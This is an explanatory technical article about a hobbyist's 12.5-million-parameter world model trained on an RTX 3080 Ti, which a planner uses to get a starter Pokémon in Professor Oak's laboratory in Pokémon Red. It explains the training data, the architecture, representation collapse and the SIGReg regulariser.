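# A small world model trained on one gaming GPU to play Pokémon Red

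## What the developer built and what the game asked of it

A world model is a neural network that predicts what an environment will do next, given its current state and an action. A program can use one to simulate actions before taking them. In September 2026, a developer who goes by stmonty described a small world model for *Pokémon Red*, a 1996 role-playing game for Nintendo's handheld Game Boy. A search program used the model's predictions to choose button presses in one short scene, where the player picks a first Pokémon, and succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts.

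stmonty's blog post, "Teaching a World Model to Play Pokémon", appeared on 20 September 2026. The code is open source, on GitHub, under the name lePokeRed. A press article followed on 30 September, Tom's Hardware's *Developer trains a small AI on a single RTX 3080 Ti*. The facts about the project itself, both its figures and stmonty's remarks, rest on that article and not directly on the post or the code.

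On a discussion forum, stmonty called the work a way "to learn and have some fun", and chose this kind of model because an ordinary gaming PC can train it. The PC's graphics card was an Nvidia RTX 3080 Ti, which went on sale in 2021. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain. Training repeatedly changes them slightly to reduce the network's error. stmonty's network has about 12.5 million parameters, which would take up about 50 megabytes at four bytes each. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of parameters.

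The developer, stmonty, built on *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, March 2026), which presented a world model of about 15 million parameters that can be trained on a single graphics card in a few hours. One of the co-authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, who left Meta in 2025 to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. The paper's four test tasks were closer to robotics than to role-playing games: a dot pushes a T-shaped block into place, a dot crosses from one room to another, a simulated robot arm moves a cube, and a two-jointed arm reaches a set pose. The actions in these tasks vary continuously, like the tilt of a joystick, whereas a Game Boy button is either down or up, and one press may redraw half the screen or do nothing. It was therefore not obvious that the method would work for Pokémon Red.

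### The scene in Professor Oak's laboratory

The Game Boy has a screen of 160 by 144 pixels in four shades of grey, and eight buttons: four directions on a cross-shaped pad, plus A, B, Start and Select. In *Pokémon Red*, the player presses A to talk to people, inspect objects and confirm choices, and B to cancel. Either button moves a conversation to its next line. Start opens a menu. A button's effect therefore depends on what is on the screen. Pressing down walks the character one square down the map, but moves a cursor instead when a menu is open.

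stmonty ran the game in an emulator, a program that reproduces the console's hardware on a PC, so that other software can press the buttons and read the screen. An emulator can also copy the console's entire memory to a file and load it back later. Such a copy, a save state, lets every attempt begin from exactly the same moment. stmonty's save state sits in the laboratory of Professor Oak, the character who gives the player a first Pokémon near the start of the game.

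Three balls lie on a table in the laboratory, each with one Pokémon inside. Charmander is a fire type, Squirtle a water type and Bulbasaur a grass type, and players call the one they take their starter. To get it, the player has to press A while the character faces a ball. The game then shows a page describing the Pokémon, and another press or two brings up the question of whether the player wants it, with a box offering "yes" and "no". The cursor starts on "yes", so pressing A accepts. After a few more lines of text, the game announces that the player has received the Pokémon and offers to let them nickname it. Pressing B at the yes/no box refuses the Pokémon and closes the box, leaving the character in front of the table with nothing. The player can then start over.

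No button press in this scene is fatal, but a wrong one can waste all the presses before it, and the program plans only 14 presses at a time. Most of the events also come some time after the press that triggers them. For example, the press that opens the ball brings up a page of text, and the player gets the Pokémon several presses later.

The scene is trivial for a person. According to Tom's Hardware, stmonty acknowledged that pressing A repeatedly already works from this save state, which means that the character starts in a spot where no walking is necessary. A one-line program with no neural network would get a starter Pokémon, but stmonty wanted the model to find a working sequence without anyone writing that rule down. The scene is best read as a test of whether the network has learned what the buttons do, since it would reveal very little about skill at Pokémon.

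It is also a tiny part of the game. Once the player has a starter, a rival picks another and demands a battle. After that come an errand for the professor, a forest, caves, eight gym leaders and a final series of opponents, which together take most people more than twenty hours. stmonty's model plays none of this, nor does it play the rest of the laboratory scene. stmonty "may still try" to have it start elsewhere in the room, walk to the professor and get through his dialogue before picking a Pokémon.

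### Predicting instead of reacting

The most direct way to make a program play a game is to train a policy, a network that takes in the screen and outputs an action. Maes and colleagues compared their own method with others, including a policy trained on recordings of competent behaviour to reproduce the recorded action, given pictures of the present situation and the goal. In Oak's laboratory, such a policy would press A at a dialogue box, but it need not contain any information about what pressing A leads to.

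A world model contains only that information. Given a screen and a button press, it predicts what comes next, whether or not the press is useful. A separate program, the planner, chooses what to press. It proposes sequences of presses, runs them through the world model and keeps the sequence with the best predicted ending. *Towards General World Models* (Long, 2024), a set of lecture slides from Tsinghua University, makes the same distinction between a reflex agent, which acts without using a world model, and a planning agent, which acts by running an optimisation through one.

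A policy chooses an action in a single pass through the network, but its training limits it to the tasks in its recordings. A planner has to compute many predictions before it presses a button, but a user can give it a different goal without retraining the network, provided that the network predicts well in the relevant part of the game. Long also lists a compromise, a policy that learns to imitate the planner's choices and so avoids the search. stmonty's project uses the planner.

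The network predicts a summary of the next screen, not its pixels. A Game Boy screen has 23,040 pixels, and most of them, such as those showing floor tiles, bookshelves and the border around the text, are little help in predicting what happens next. One part of the network, the encoder, therefore condenses each screen into a list of 192 numbers, called a latent. A second part, the predictor, takes latents and button presses and outputs the latent of the next screen. Researchers call this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Other world models generate the pixels, and Maes and colleagues cite several, including learned simulators of *Minecraft* and *Counter-Strike* that produce new frames in response to a player's actions. Not having to generate pixels is a large part of what keeps the network small enough for a gaming card.

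The drawback is that nobody can tell what a latent contains by looking at it. To find out, Maes and colleagues trained an extra network, used only for inspection, to turn latents back into pictures. The pictures showed the right scene, although nothing in the original training had required the latents to preserve it. Pictures made from predicted latents in the robot-arm task kept the overall layout but lost finer details, such as the angle of the gripper. Those details matter little when the task is to move a cube, but in *Pokémon Red* a small detail can decide the outcome of a scene. Moving the cursor from "yes" to "no" changes less than one per cent of the screen, and an encoder that blurs the two would leave the planner unable to tell accepting a Pokémon from turning it down.

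The training was also reward-free, with no score or other signal of success. In reinforcement learning, the more familiar approach, a programmer decides what earns points (a new area, a won battle) and the program adjusts itself to collect more of them. LeWorldModel learns only from recorded screens and the actions between them. The recordings need not show good play, but they must cover enough of what can happen. stmonty followed the same plan with recordings from the laboratory. The model was trained only to predict accurately, so a press that led to Squirtle counted for no more than one that walked the character into a wall. The goal was used only afterwards, in planning.

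This separation is attractive, but an accurate world model does not guarantee good play. *LeMario* (Bai, 2026) describes a similar hobby project from July 2026, which rebuilt LeWorldModel from scratch and trained it on *Super Mario Bros.* The model predicted well, even on stretches of play it had not seen in training, and its forecasts five steps ahead beat strong baselines. The planner brought Mario to within a few pixels of the right place when the goal picture was taken from close by. When Bai moved the goal farther into the level, Mario could not reliably get over the first major obstacle. stmonty's planner works in conditions nearer to those in which Bai's succeeded, because the scene in Oak's laboratory is short and its ending is only a handful of button presses away.

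### One attempt from start to finish

An attempt begins when the emulator loads the save state and the laboratory appears. The encoder turns that screen into 192 numbers. The system then completes its plan without using the game.

The planner needs a goal. In LeWorldModel, the goal is a picture of the desired outcome, which the encoder turns into a latent, as it does with every other screen. For the starter scene, a natural choice would be a screen from just after the player has received a Pokémon. The program measures how far a predicted ending is from the goal by adding up the squared differences between the numbers in their latents.

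Next, the planner generates hundreds of candidate sequences, each 14 presses long. For each candidate, the predictor uses the latent of the real screen and the first press to compute the next latent. It then uses that predicted latent and the second press to compute the one after, and so on to the end of the sequence, producing a chain of predictions called a rollout. After the first step, each prediction is based on the previous prediction instead of a real screen.

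Suppose two candidates are identical except at the "yes" or "no" box, where one has A and the other has B. If the network has learned what these buttons do, the two rollouts diverge at that press. The rollout with A moves towards latents like those of the screens that announce a new Pokémon, while the one with B returns towards the latent of a character standing at a table. The rollout with A ends closer to the target, so the planner prefers it. If the network has not learned the difference, both rollouts end at similar latents and the planner has no basis for choosing between them.

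The planner keeps the candidates with the best predicted endings, generates new ones that resemble them, and repeats the process for several rounds. It finishes with a single sequence of 14 presses, and the emulator receives no input until then. The game's own rules then determine whether the player ends up with a starter, regardless of what the model predicted.

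## How recorded play shows what each button does

The planner can tell accepting a Pokémon from refusing it only if the network predicts different screens after A and after B. The network learns what each button does only from recordings. Tom's Hardware reports that these contain 42,382 grayscale frames from more than 1,000 runs, made with the save state in Professor Oak's laboratory, so an average run was about 40 frames long. Some runs followed scripted routes, others followed the same routes with random presses mixed in, and the rest were random wandering.

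This is a small collection by the standards of the method. Maes and colleagues' smallest training set, for the task of crossing from one room to another, had 10,000 recordings averaging 92 steps. Their block-pushing set had 20,000 recordings averaging 196 steps, or nearly four million steps in all. Bai trained a Super Mario model on 737,134 frames, about 17 times as many as stmonty used, but those frames came from 32 levels, while stmonty's show one room and the text that appears in it. Recording in grayscale loses nothing because the Game Boy's screen has no colour.

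### What one training example holds

At its simplest, a training example consists of a screen, the button pressed and the screen that came next. The starter scene would produce examples like these:

| Screen before | Button | Screen after |
|---|---|---|
| Character faces a ball | A | Page describing the Pokémon |
| Character faces a ball | Down | Character faces away from the table |
| Ordinary line of dialogue | A | Next line |
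| Ordinary line of dialogue | B | Next line |
| Box with the cursor on "yes" | A | Text on the way to receiving the Pokémon |
| Box with the cursor on "yes" | B | Character at the table with no Pokémon |
| Box with the cursor on "yes" | Down | Same box with the cursor on "no" |

The entries in the first and last columns stand for plain images, since the recordings contain no descriptions in words.

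LeWorldModel trains on slightly longer pieces, each with four consecutive frames and their actions. The extra frames supply some recent history, which helps because a single image cannot show, for example, whether a character is in the middle of a step. The pieces can overlap, so a run of 42 frames contains 39 of them. If the project kept that length, stmonty's recordings would yield a little under 40,000 pieces.

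The time between two screens also affects what an example can show. Maes and colleagues keep every fifth frame and group the five actions in between into one block. Bai used the same spacing for Super Mario, where each block is a grid of five moments by six buttons. Tom's Hardware does not report stmonty's spacing, but five frames would almost certainly have been too few. The Game Boy draws about 60 frames a second, so 14 presses at that spacing would last little more than a second. The game prints its text letter by letter, and the lines between the ball and the new Pokémon take longer than that to appear. Even walking one square takes around 16 frames. If a recording stored the next screen too soon after each press, most buttons would appear to do nothing.

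A longer gap between screens does little harm in *Pokémon Red*, because the game mostly stands still until the player presses a button. In *Super Mario*, the enemies keep moving, and a whole jump could happen during a long gap.

Tom's Hardware does not list the buttons that stmonty allowed. Bai's six were the four directions, A and B, which would also be enough for the starter scene. Leaving out Start and Select would also reduce the amount of recorded play needed, because the network must be trained on examples of each button on every kind of screen.

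### Why clean runs are not enough

To collect recordings, stmonty used some scripts that always pick a starter without a mistake, which is the easiest method. These scripts press the same button every time the same kind of screen appears. The developer worried that a model trained only on clean runs, where the script presses A at every dialogue box, would "never learn what B does there".

Statisticians call this problem confounding. Two possible causes always occur together, so their effects cannot be separated using the data. If a doctor gives a drug only to the sickest patients, nobody can tell from the hospital's records whether the drug or the illness caused a bad outcome. In a clean run, the screen determines the button, so the next screen can be predicted from the present screen alone. A network that ignores the button then makes no more errors than one that uses it, so training does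 not favour the network that uses the button, even though planning requires it.

The problem appears during planning, when the planner tries button sequences that no script would produce. The network still outputs a latent for "B at the yes/no box", but the training recordings contain no example of that case to correct it. The network will probably predict the usual continuation, in which the player gets the Pokémon, because that followed the box in every run. A plan with B would then score as well as a plan with A, so the planner might choose it and refuse the Pokémon by mistake.

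Random presses break the link between screen and button, which is also why medical researchers assign patients to treatments at random. Suppose that clean runs contain 1,000 dialogue screens and the script presses A at every one, giving 1,000 examples of A and none of B. If a program replaces a fifth of those presses with a random choice among the eight buttons, each equally likely, about 25 of the 200 random presses will be B and about 25 will be A. The recordings will then hold roughly 825 examples of A, 25 of B and 150 of the other six buttons combined.

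Few of the 25 B presses show how B differs from A. Both buttons advance an ordinary line of dialogue, but they do different things at a yes/no box. If one dialogue screen in ten is such a box, only two or three of the B presses will land on one, and the other 22 or so will show B advancing the text. A network could fit nearly all of these examples by treating A and B as the same button. It would then be wrong at the yes/no boxes, where pressing the wrong button can lose the player a Pokémon.

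More noise would produce more examples of B at the box, but it would also spoil more of the routes. If a route needs 14 particular presses and the program replaces a fifth of all presses at random, each one has an 82.5 per cent chance of matching the script, since the random choice is occasionally the right button. All 14 match in about 7 per cent of runs. If the program replaces half the presses, the figure drops to about one run in 3,000. This calculation exaggerates the damage, because many stray presses are harmless (B at a line of text, for instance, or a direction while the text is printing). Still, a recording with a lot of noise will seldom reach the end of the scene.

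That is a good reason for mixing three kinds of play. The clean routes guarantee that the recordings include the ending, which the network must have seen in order to predict. The noisy routes stay near the useful path and show what happens when a press goes wrong there. They probably also include some recoveries and some stretches of misdirected play. If a script is a fixed list of presses, one wrong press can put it out of step with the game, so the remaining presses land on screens they weren't chosen for. Such stretches would be bad examples for a policy that imitates its recordings, but they are useful for training a world model because they show what the game did after every press.

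Random wandering shows the rest of the room, including the walls, the furniture, and the character walking away from the table. The planner needs this data too, because its first candidate plans are mostly guesses and many would send the character in the wrong direction. It can reject these plans only if the network can predict that they end badly.

*Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (Savov, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) proposed training world models only on data from a random agent in many virtual environments, because recordings of people or of purpose-built programs are slow and expensive to collect. Random presses are easy to record in an emulator, but Tom's Hardware reports that in Oak's laboratory they won no starter in the comparison with stmonty's planner. A collection made only from random play would therefore probably contain few examples of the ending.

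Maes and colleagues ask only that recordings "sufficiently cover the environment dynamics". Their own recordings came from several kinds of player. A simple program with added noise steered the dot towards the door and then towards its target. Experts supplied the block-pushing recordings, and a program trained by reinforcement learning moved the two-jointed arm.

A model trained only on expert play did well at the block-pushing task, probably because the experts' actions varied slightly. Two experts who push the same block will use slightly different angles and speeds, and the network can learn from these variations how the outcome depends on the action. A Game Boy script either presses A or doesn't, and examples of A don't show what B would have done, so stmonty's concern could still apply to Pokémon.

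Maes and colleagues list low diversity as a weakness of this method, because in simple environments it makes it harder for training to spread the latents out as intended. They suggest this may be why their model did worse than its rivals on the easy two-room task. One small laboratory in four shades of grey is also a simple environment, so stmonty had another reason to want varied recordings, besides showing what B does.

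The recordings probably still covered the scene unevenly. Every run starts from the same save, so the opening screen appears more than 1,000 times, and the random presses lead from it to many different outcomes. The yes/no box appears only in runs that got as far as opening a ball, so examples become scarcer towards the end of the scene. Tom's Hardware does not report how many runs there were of each kind, or what share of the presses in the noisy routes was random, so we don't know how often B was pressed at that box.

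### Did the model discover what each button does?

According to the headline of the Tom's Hardware article, the model "discovered what each button does by predicting what happens next". This is partly fair, because nobody programmed in the rule that A confirms and B cancels, and the network learned the effects from the recordings.

In LeWorldModel, every training example includes the action as an input, so the network did not have to work out which button had been pressed. For a Game Boy, this input could be a row of eight numbers, one per button, with a 1 for the button that was down and a 0 for the rest. The network learns what each position means entirely from the screens that follow. If stmonty had swapped the columns for A and B throughout the recordings, the network would have learned just as well, and the planner would have worked as long as it used the swapped columns too.

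Scripts and a random number generator chose the button presses, and the network learned from the results, so "discovered" does not mean that the model experimented with the controls. What it learned applies to only one room. These recordings cannot show, for example, that B backs out of a list of attacks in a battle.

A low prediction error does not show that the network uses the labels. Neighbouring screens tend to look alike, and many presses in this scene change nothing, such as a direction pressed while text is printing. A network could therefore achieve a low average error by returning the latent it was given.

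One check is therefore to compare the network's error with that of a baseline that predicts no change. The baseline uses the latent of the current screen as its prediction for the next one. Both are tested on recordings that were not used in training, and the network's error should be clearly lower. The comparison is most informative on examples where something changed, because the baseline is perfect on all the others.

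Beating that guess shows that the network has learned something about how the game progresses, but it could have done so without using the buttons. One line of dialogue usually follows another, for example, so a network that ignored the buttons could still predict the next line correctly most of the time. To check whether the network uses the buttons, the tester keeps the real screens and shuffles the button presses among the examples. The error should rise if the network uses the buttons and stay the same if it predicts from the screens alone.

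Bai ran both checks on the Super Mario model, which passed. The results would need careful interpretation in Oak's laboratory. In the invented recordings above, more than four-fifths of the labels at dialogue screens are A, so about two-thirds of the examples would keep the same button after the shuffle. Many of the other swaps would also make no difference, because A and B both advance ordinary text. A network that had learned the buttons well might therefore show only a small rise in error.

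Testing on held-out recordings could also give misleading results. Two clean runs of the same script from the same save may be almost identical, so a network trained on one and tested on the other would mostly reproduce what it had already seen. Runs with random button presses are a harder test.

An emulator allows a more direct test. The tester could save the state at the yes/no box, press A and store the result, then reload and press B. This gives two real outcomes from the same screen. The predicted latent for each button should be closer to that button's outcome than to the other's.

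Tom's Hardware reports none of these checks for stmonty's model, but the attempts in the game provide some indirect evidence. Plans made with the trained network got a starter 52 times in 100, compared with once for an untrained network. If the trained network had ignored the buttons, the planner would have had no basis for choosing among them, so the labels almost certainly had some influence on the predictions. It is less clear how much the network learned about B. Pressing A repeatedly is enough to get a starter from this save, so a network that only associated A with progress could have led the planner to one without representing what happens when the player refuses a starter.

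### Recordings without button labels

Labelling the actions took stmonty no extra work, because the software that pressed the buttons could also record each press. Most recordings of games, such as videos on the internet, show the screen but not which buttons the player pressed. Maes and colleagues list LeWorldModel's dependence on labelled actions as one of its limitations and suggest inverse dynamics modelling as a way to reduce it.

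An inverse dynamics model infers which button was pressed from the screens before and after. This is often easier than predicting what follows a press, which requires a network to learn the rules of the game. If the character has moved one square to the left, for example, the movement shows that the player pressed left.

*Building a Latent World Model of DOOM* (lucrbvi, May 2026) used this approach for the 1993 shooting game *DOOM*. Its world model has 20 million parameters, also builds on the LeWorldModel paper, and learned from two hours of raw play. The developer chose *DOOM* partly because so much footage of it is online, but footage without actions cannot train this kind of world model.

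To label the footage with actions, lucrbvi used Video PreTraining, a method OpenAI published in 2022. After recording a small amount of play together with the actions, lucrbvi trained an inverse dynamics model on these recordings to infer actions from the surrounding video. The inverse dynamics model then supplied an action for every frame of the unlabelled footage, so the world model could train on that footage.

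*Learning to play* (2025) applies the same idea on a larger scale, with one inverse dynamics model for many 3D games. The model is trained on a large collection of human play with recorded controls so that it can fill in the missing actions for an even larger body of public gameplay video.

Nvidia's DreamDojo, a world model for robots, first trains without labeled actions. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*, it trained on 44,000 hours of first-person video of people. Instead of motor commands, it used "latent actions", compact codes for whatever changed between one moment and the next. A second round of training, on a particular robot, then fits the model to that robot's controls. A Pokémon model trained this way might first learn that a cursor can move down or a box can close, and only later learn which buttons cause these changes.

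Inferred labels are guesses, and the screen does not always show which button was pressed. In *Pokémon Red*, for example, A and B both advance dialogue and produce the same screens. Confusing them there would do little harm, since they have the same effect. Delayed effects are a bigger problem. If the screen changes some time after a press, an inverse dynamics model may assign the press to the wrong moment, and the world model will then learn the wrong timing.

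Labelling also doesn't change which situations the recordings cover. People who play *Pokémon Red* rarely refuse the Pokémon they have just walked up to, so footage of the starter scene would have very few examples of B at the yes/no box, much like stmonty's clean scripts. This would be true even if an inverse dynamics model labelled every press correctly.

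## How the network learns to predict the next screen

Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor together. If oₜ is the screen at step t, aₜ the button press and zₜ the latent, then

zₜ = enc(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

where the hat marks a prediction. Tom's Hardware reports that stmonty trained the model from scratch, so both networks began with random parameters. The article gives no layer sizes, but the model follows the design of LeWorldModel (LeWM for short), which Maes and colleagues describe layer by layer.

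### From a screen to a latent

The LeWM encoder is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of square patches. It receives colour images of 224 by 224 pixels and divides each into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch holds 588 numbers, three colour values for each of its 196 pixels, and the first layer condenses them into a list of 192 numbers. The network then adds position information to each list, since it could not otherwise distinguish a text box at the top of the screen from one at the bottom. An extra list that doesn't correspond to any patch, called the class token, gathers information about the whole image.

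Twelve layers process these 257 lists. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every list with a mixture of the others, weighted according to what the lists contain. A small network then processes each list separately. In the starter scene, attention could combine the patch that shows the cursor with the patch that shows the word "yes", because neither means much alone. After the last layer, the encoder keeps only the class token, and a short final network called the projector turns it into the latent.

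The projector is needed because a vision transformer ends with layer normalisation, which rescales each list so that its 192 numbers have a fixed average and spread. According to Maes and colleagues, this restricts the latents too much for the part of training that prevents collapse. Their projector uses batch normalisation instead, which standardises each number across many screens and leaves individual latents free to differ in size.

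A Game Boy screen is smaller than the images in the paper, and the cursor at the yes/no box fills one 8-by-8-pixel tile. If stmonty enlarged the screens to 224 by 224, the cursor would measure about 11 by 12 pixels, smaller than one patch. The screens for accepting and refusing a Pokémon would then differ in only a handful of the 256 patches, and the encoder would have to preserve that difference through twelve layers into the latent.

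### How a button press changes the prediction

The predictor is also a transformer, with six layers, but it works on latents instead of patches. It takes up to three consecutive latents and the buttons pressed at those moments, and predicts the latent that follows each one. A training piece of four frames gives three predictions: the second frame from the first, the third from the first two, and the fourth from the first three. A causal mask stops each position from using later frames, which would give away the answer.

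The button press enters every layer. A small network first converts the action into a list of 192 numbers, and each predictor layer uses that list to compute three kinds of control, which Bai explains in the write-up of the Super Mario model. A shift adds something to each feature, a scale turns the feature up or down, and a gate sets how strongly the layer changes the current state. Written for one feature x, which the layer has already normalised, the update is

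new value = old value + gate × f((1 + scale) × x + shift)

where f is either the attention step or the small network after it. Each step has its own shift, scale and gate, so a press supplies six lists of 192 numbers to every layer. This technique is called adaptive layer normalisation.

Scaling suits a game in which a button's effect depends on the screen, whereas a shift adds the same amount on every screen. Suppose one feature is large when a yes/no box is open and zero otherwise. If the network learns a high scale for that feature when the player presses B, pressing B at the box makes the feature much larger, and later layers can use it to predict that the box will close. On an ordinary line of dialogue the feature is zero, so scaling it changes nothing, and A and B can lead to the same prediction.

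The controls all start at zero. Because the gates are zero, each layer passes its input through unchanged, and the button doesn't affect the first predictions. Training then opens the gates gradually. Maes and colleagues started the controls at zero to keep training stable, because random button effects in six layers would disturb the predictor before it had learned anything about the screens.

### Where 12.5 million parameters could come from

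The paper gives a total of about 15 million parameters, with roughly 5 million in the encoder and 10 million in the predictor. *CARE-WM* (Lin and Zhao, 2026), which introduces a later training method that keeps the LeWM architecture, lists the size of each layer. These sizes give about 5.5 million parameters for the encoder, 10.8 million for the predictor, and 1.7 million for the two projectors (the predictor has one as well) and the network for the actions combined, which brings the total to about 18 million.

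stmonty's network has 12.5 million. Small grey screens would account for only about 100,000 of the difference, because the encoder applies the same weights to every patch however many patches there are. The rest must come from fewer or smaller layers. Cutting the predictor from six layers to three would leave about 12.6 million, for instance, but other cuts could give the same total, and Tom's Hardware does not report which ones stmonty made.

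When Maes and colleagues shrank their predictor, success at the block-pushing task fell from 96 to 81 per cent, and when they enlarged it, success fell to 87 per cent. Dropout, which randomly sets some of the predictor's internal numbers to zero during training, mattered about as much. Success was 78 per cent without dropout, 96 per cent at a rate of 0.1 and 67 per cent at a rate of 0.5. These figures come from a task with continuous movement and much more data, so the best size for Oak's laboratory may be different.

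### Why a low prediction error can be worthless

After each prediction, the training program encodes the real next screen and compares the two latents. The prediction loss is the average of the squared differences:

prediction loss = average of (ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁)² over the 192 numbers

If a latent had only three numbers, and the network predicted (0.5, −1.0, 0.2) when the true latent was (0.7, −1.0, −0.2), the squared differences would be 0.04, 0 and 0.16, and the loss would be their average, about 0.07. The program calculates how a small change to each parameter would alter the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and moves on to the next batch of recordings.

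The trouble is that the encoder also produces the target. A network that predicts pixels has to match a real picture, which training cannot change. Here, training can lower the loss by making the predictions better or by making the latents easier to predict, and the easiest latent to predict is one that never changes. Suppose the encoder gives every screen the same latent c, and the predictor always outputs c. Then

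(ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁)² = (c − c)² = 0

for every screen and every button. The loss is perfect and the network knows nothing about the game. This is representation collapse. A planner that used such a network would find every plan exactly as close to the goal as every other.

Training can reach collapse gradually, because shrinking the latents reduces the error at every stage. If the encoder shrinks all its latents to a tenth of their size and the predictor shrinks its outputs to match, the squared error falls to a hundredth of what it was, although the predictions are no better. In a partial version called dimensional collapse, the latents still differ but only along a few directions, so most of the 192 numbers add no information.

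Before LeWM, researchers had several ways to prevent this, such as making the network reproduce the picture. *PokeDreamer Checkpoints & Demos (v1)* describes another *Pokémon Red* world model that does this. It shrinks the screen to 40 by 36 pixels and condenses it into 32 numbers, from which a second network has to rebuild the image. The second network cannot rebuild different images from a constant latent, so training penalises total collapse. But the rebuilding error is averaged over the whole screen, and the cursor takes up about 0.3 per cent of it, so losing the cursor adds little to the error. When Maes and colleagues added a rebuilding loss to LeWM, success at block-pushing fell from 96 to 86 per cent, perhaps because the latents had to carry visual detail irrelevant to the task.

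A second option is to freeze an encoder that someone else has already trained. DINO-WM, one of the rivals in the LeWM paper, does this with an encoder trained on about 124 million images. Freezing prevents collapse, but it also keeps the encoder from adapting to the game. Other methods take the targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, or add several penalties. PLDM, the closest rival to LeWM, trains its encoder from scratch with a loss that has seven terms and six weights to tune, while LeWM's loss has two terms and one weight.

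### How SIGReg keeps the latents apart

The second term is SIGReg, short for Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization. Balestriero and LeCun, who also co-wrote LeWM, introduced it in *LeJEPA* (2025). SIGReg measures how far a batch of latents is from an isotropic Gaussian distribution, and training lowers that distance together with the prediction loss. In such a distribution, each of the 192 numbers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and none of them can be predicted from the others, so the cloud of latents is equally wide in every direction. A collapsed encoder, whose cloud is a single point, gets a large penalty.

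Many other distributions would also rule out collapse. Balestriero and LeCun chose this one because they proved that, for a given total variance, it minimises certain errors when someone later uses the latents for a task that was unknown during training. That roughly fits reward-free training, although their proofs concern tasks such as classification, not planning.

Testing 192 dimensions at once would take far more data than one batch contains, so SIGReg tests one dimension at a time. It picks a random direction, represented by a list u of 192 numbers with a total length of one, and projects each latent onto it:

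hₙ = u · zₙ

SIGReg reduces each latent to a single number, its position along one direction. If the latents are Gaussian, these positions follow a bell curve. SIGReg uses the Epps–Pulley statistical test, from 1983, to check whether they do, then repeats the test for other directions and averages the results. Maes and colleagues use 1,024 directions.

The Epps–Pulley test compares waves. For a frequency s, it computes the average of cos(s × hₙ) and the average of sin(s × hₙ) over the batch. Together, these averages form the empirical characteristic function, φ̂(s). For a perfect bell curve, the cosine average is exp(−s²/2) and the sine average is 0. The test squares the gap between the two, weights it by w(s), which favours low frequencies, and sums over all frequencies:

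T = N ∫ |φ̂(s) − exp(−s²/2)|² w(s) ds

N is the number of latents in the batch. The formula in the LeWM paper leaves out this factor, but Lin and Zhao include it when they describe LeWM's penalty, and Balestriero and LeCun include it in their published code. The program replaces the integral with a sum over a small number of frequencies. Balestriero and LeCun's code uses 17.

The table illustrates the test with the cosine averages for three invented sets of positions along one direction. All three sets are symmetrical around zero, so their sine averages are 0.

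| Positions along one direction | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect bell curve (the target) | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Spread out: −1.28, −0.52, 0, 0.52, 1.28 | 0.66 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| Two clumps: −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 |
| Collapsed: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With weights of exp(−s²/2), the squared gaps add up to about 0.003 for the spread-out positions, 0.055 for the two clumps and 0.206 for the collapsed set. The two clumps have the same average (0) and variance (1) as the target, so they would pass a test of only those two quantities. They also look almost normal at s = 1, but differ more clearly from the target at higher frequencies.

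Balestriero and LeCun also considered tests that compare only a few summary quantities, such as the average, variance and skew, but the wrong distribution can match all of these. Adding more quantities makes the training signal unstable, because it involves high powers of the data. Other tests sort the values first, which is slow across several graphics cards and hard to combine with training by small adjustments. The Epps–Pulley test uses cosines and sines, which always lie between −1 and 1, so no single odd latent can produce a very large correction.

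One-dimensional tests are enough because, by the Cramér–Wold theorem of 1936, two distributions that look the same along every direction are the same distribution. Checking only a few directions can miss a difference. Balestriero and LeCun give the example of an X-shaped cloud whose horizontal and vertical profiles are both perfect bell curves, so that only a slanted projection reveals the X. No program can test infinitely many directions, but SIGReg draws new ones at each training step, so the encoder cannot settle into a shape that passes the tests only along a fixed set. In Balestriero and LeCun's experiments, as few as 16 directions, redrawn at each step, could beat thousands of fixed ones. Maes and colleagues found that the number of directions made little difference to LeWM.

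### How the two terms balance

The full training loss is

loss = prediction loss + 0.1 × SIGReg

Even with a weight of 0.1, SIGReg adds a large penalty when the latents collapse. With the weighting in Balestriero and LeCun's code and LeWM's batches of 128 pieces, Lin and Zhao's formulas for SIGReg give an average of about 1.06 for perfectly Gaussian latents and about 52 when every latent is zero. Collapse onto any other single point gives a value at least as high. Multiplied by 0.1, the value of 52 gives the collapsed network a total loss of about 5.2, even though its predictions are perfect.

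A network whose latents are Gaussian but whose predictor has learned nothing and always outputs zeros has a much lower loss than a collapsed one. The variance of each number is 1, so the prediction loss is about 1 and the total is about 1.1. From there, the only way to lower the loss substantially is to predict well. Together, the two terms favour information that differs from screen to screen (otherwise SIGReg would be high) and that follows from the previous screen and the button (otherwise the prediction loss would be high). The character's position and the progress of a conversation both fit this description.

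SIGReg is much weaker against partial collapse. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) calculates how an uneven cloud of latents looks along a random direction. If half of 192 dimensions collapse completely and the variance of the other half doubles, the variance along a random direction typically differs from 1 by only about 0.1, because the direction mixes all the dimensions. In a batch of 128, chance alone causes differences of about that size. The SIGReg score rises from 1.06 to roughly 1.2, so an encoder could lose half its dimensions and add less than 0.02 to the loss.

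That may help in Oak's laboratory, where the character's position, the line of text and the cursor's position do not amount to 192 independent quantities. An encoder forced to fill every dimension might fill some of them with noise. But the same looseness means that a good SIGReg score is no evidence that the latents have kept a particular detail.

Lin and Zhao point out another flaw, which is that SIGReg keeps adjusting the latents after they have reached their target. Because a batch is a finite sample, even ideal latents score about 1 rather than 0, and slightly narrower latents would score a little lower. Their method automatically lowers SIGReg's weight once the latents are close enough to Gaussian. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) instead applies the test separately within several lower-dimensional parts of the latent space. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) keeps the Gaussian constraint in a newer model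 that can also propose actions directly.

LeWM works with a fairly wide range of SIGReg weights. In the block-pushing task, success stayed above 80 per cent for weights between 0.01 and 0.2 but dropped sharply at 0.5, where SIGReg outweighed the prediction loss. Maes and colleagues found that performance fell when latents had fewer than about 184 numbers and hardly improved above that, so there is little room to shorten the 192-number latents that stmonty kept. During training, the SIGReg score fell quickly and levelled off, while the prediction loss kept falling steadily.

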